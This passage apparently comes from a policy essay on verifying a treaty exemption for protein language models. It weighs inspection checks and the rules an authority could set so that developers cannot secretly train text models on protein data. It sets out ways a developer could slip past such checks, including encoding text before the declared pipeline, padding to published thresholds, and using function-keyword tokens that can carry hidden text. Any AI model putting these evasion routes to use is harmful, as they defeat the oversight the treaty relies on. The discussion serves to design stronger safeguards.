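An honest company with an unusual collection of proteins might fail both the loss and frequency checks because of that collection, so two failures would be weaker evidence than the multiplication suggests.

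A *Bayesian network*, a diagram that links each result to its possible causes and gives each link a probability, can handle such connections by counting a shared cause only once. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) applies the method to arms-control inspections. It argues that the networks can combine measurements with subjective judgements, and that diplomats may be able to understand the diagrams. A network for AI training would still need realistic pass rates, which an experiment with deliberately deceptive runs could begin to provide.

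Those rates would change once developers knew the checks. Baker and colleagues argue that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, because a rational cheat chooses the route with the lowest chance of detection. A loss check that catches 90 per cent of careless cheats might catch far fewer who prepared for it.

### Rules to write into the exemption

An authority can make the inspector's work easier by attaching conditions to the exemption. All of them cost honest researchers something.

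The authority could require developers to fix every vocabulary, input layer and output layer before training starts. Any new tensor would then be a breach, and the inspector would not have to guess its purpose. ESM3 would have broken this rule, because its developers added an input for each protein's source organism, with a vocabulary of 40,000 terms, in the last 30,000 training steps. They would have had to plan this feature from the start, wait for approval or do without it. Researchers also train finished models to do new tasks. *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models* (2026) describes ProstT5, a version of the protein model ProtT5 trained further to translate between amino-acid sequences and an alphabet for protein structure.

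The main objection to this rule is that it stops applying when the training run ends. Someone could later add text layers to the company's backbone, as Bolmo's developers did with theirs, and the work could take too little computing to need approval under the draft treaty. The exemption's conditions should therefore apply to all later training of the same weights, whatever its size.

Forbidding unexplained vocabulary entries would burden developers little, because they could still add padding rows for speed if they declared them and left them unused. Banning custom transformations would be much more restrictive, as ESM3 illustrates. Its developers used a list of 68,103 keywords to count the words and phrases in English descriptions of what each part of a protein does, then compressed the counts into eight tokens for each amino acid. The tokens don't look like English, but together they can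 hold 64 bits, or eight bytes of text, at every position, compared with about half a byte for an amino-acid letter. An inspector who read only ESM3's 29-entry amino-acid vocabulary would overlook the input with the most room for text.

A complete ban would stop scientists from using such keywords to tell a model what kind of protein to design. The authority could instead permit transformations it has approved in advance, perhaps through the draft treaty's technique whitelist, and have the inspector run them from a trusted copy of the code. The main objection is that a cheat can encode the text before it enters the declared pipeline, so this rule works only if the inspector also traces the raw files.

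It also makes sense to ask for the narrowest vocabulary that serves the science. This would barely limit a model that only reads protein sequences, but other models would lose abilities. Biohub's *ESM3* explains that the developers turned structure and function into tokens so that one model could work with them alongside sequences, and the structure tokens alone have 4,096 values. *Protein Large Language Models* (2025) covers systems that let users upload a protein and ask questions about it in conversation. A strict rule would exclude these systems, although an authority might want to treat them as language models anyway.

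The main objection is that a narrow vocabulary doesn't show what the backbone has learned. *Design Proteins Using Large Language Models* (2024) adapts general language models, including Mistral-7B and two versions of Llama, to generate proteins, and retrains their tokenizers. Such a model could satisfy a rule about vocabulary even though its weights came from a language model. Narrowing an already small vocabulary also barely reduces its capacity to carry text. Each of ESM-2's 27 sequence symbols can hold at most 4.75 bits, compared with 4.32 if only the 20 common amino acids are allowed. The rule is useful mainly because it forces anyone cheating to encode text, and the inspector may find the code.

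Finally, the authority could require a separate loss for every document, with long documents split into shorter windows. ESM3's proteins average 277 amino acids, so the company's 2 trillion tokens would make about 7.2 billion documents. At four bytes per loss, the list would take up only 29 gigabytes. The burden on honest researchers would be false alarms. If one genuine document in a thousand looked suspicious, the company would have 7.2 million to explain, and software would have to sort them into protein families before anyone could examine them.

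The main objection is that a developer could cheat by adding just enough random letters to reach a published threshold. The authority can reduce this risk by also requiring developers to keep the training tokens, so that inspectors can re-examine them with better methods later. Baker and colleagues suggest that the possibility of later analysis might deter cheating even while current tests are unreliable. At one byte per token, all the tokens from the company's run would fit on a two-terabyte drive, which Baker and colleagues price at $90, though a company with confidential sequences would also have to pay for secure storage.
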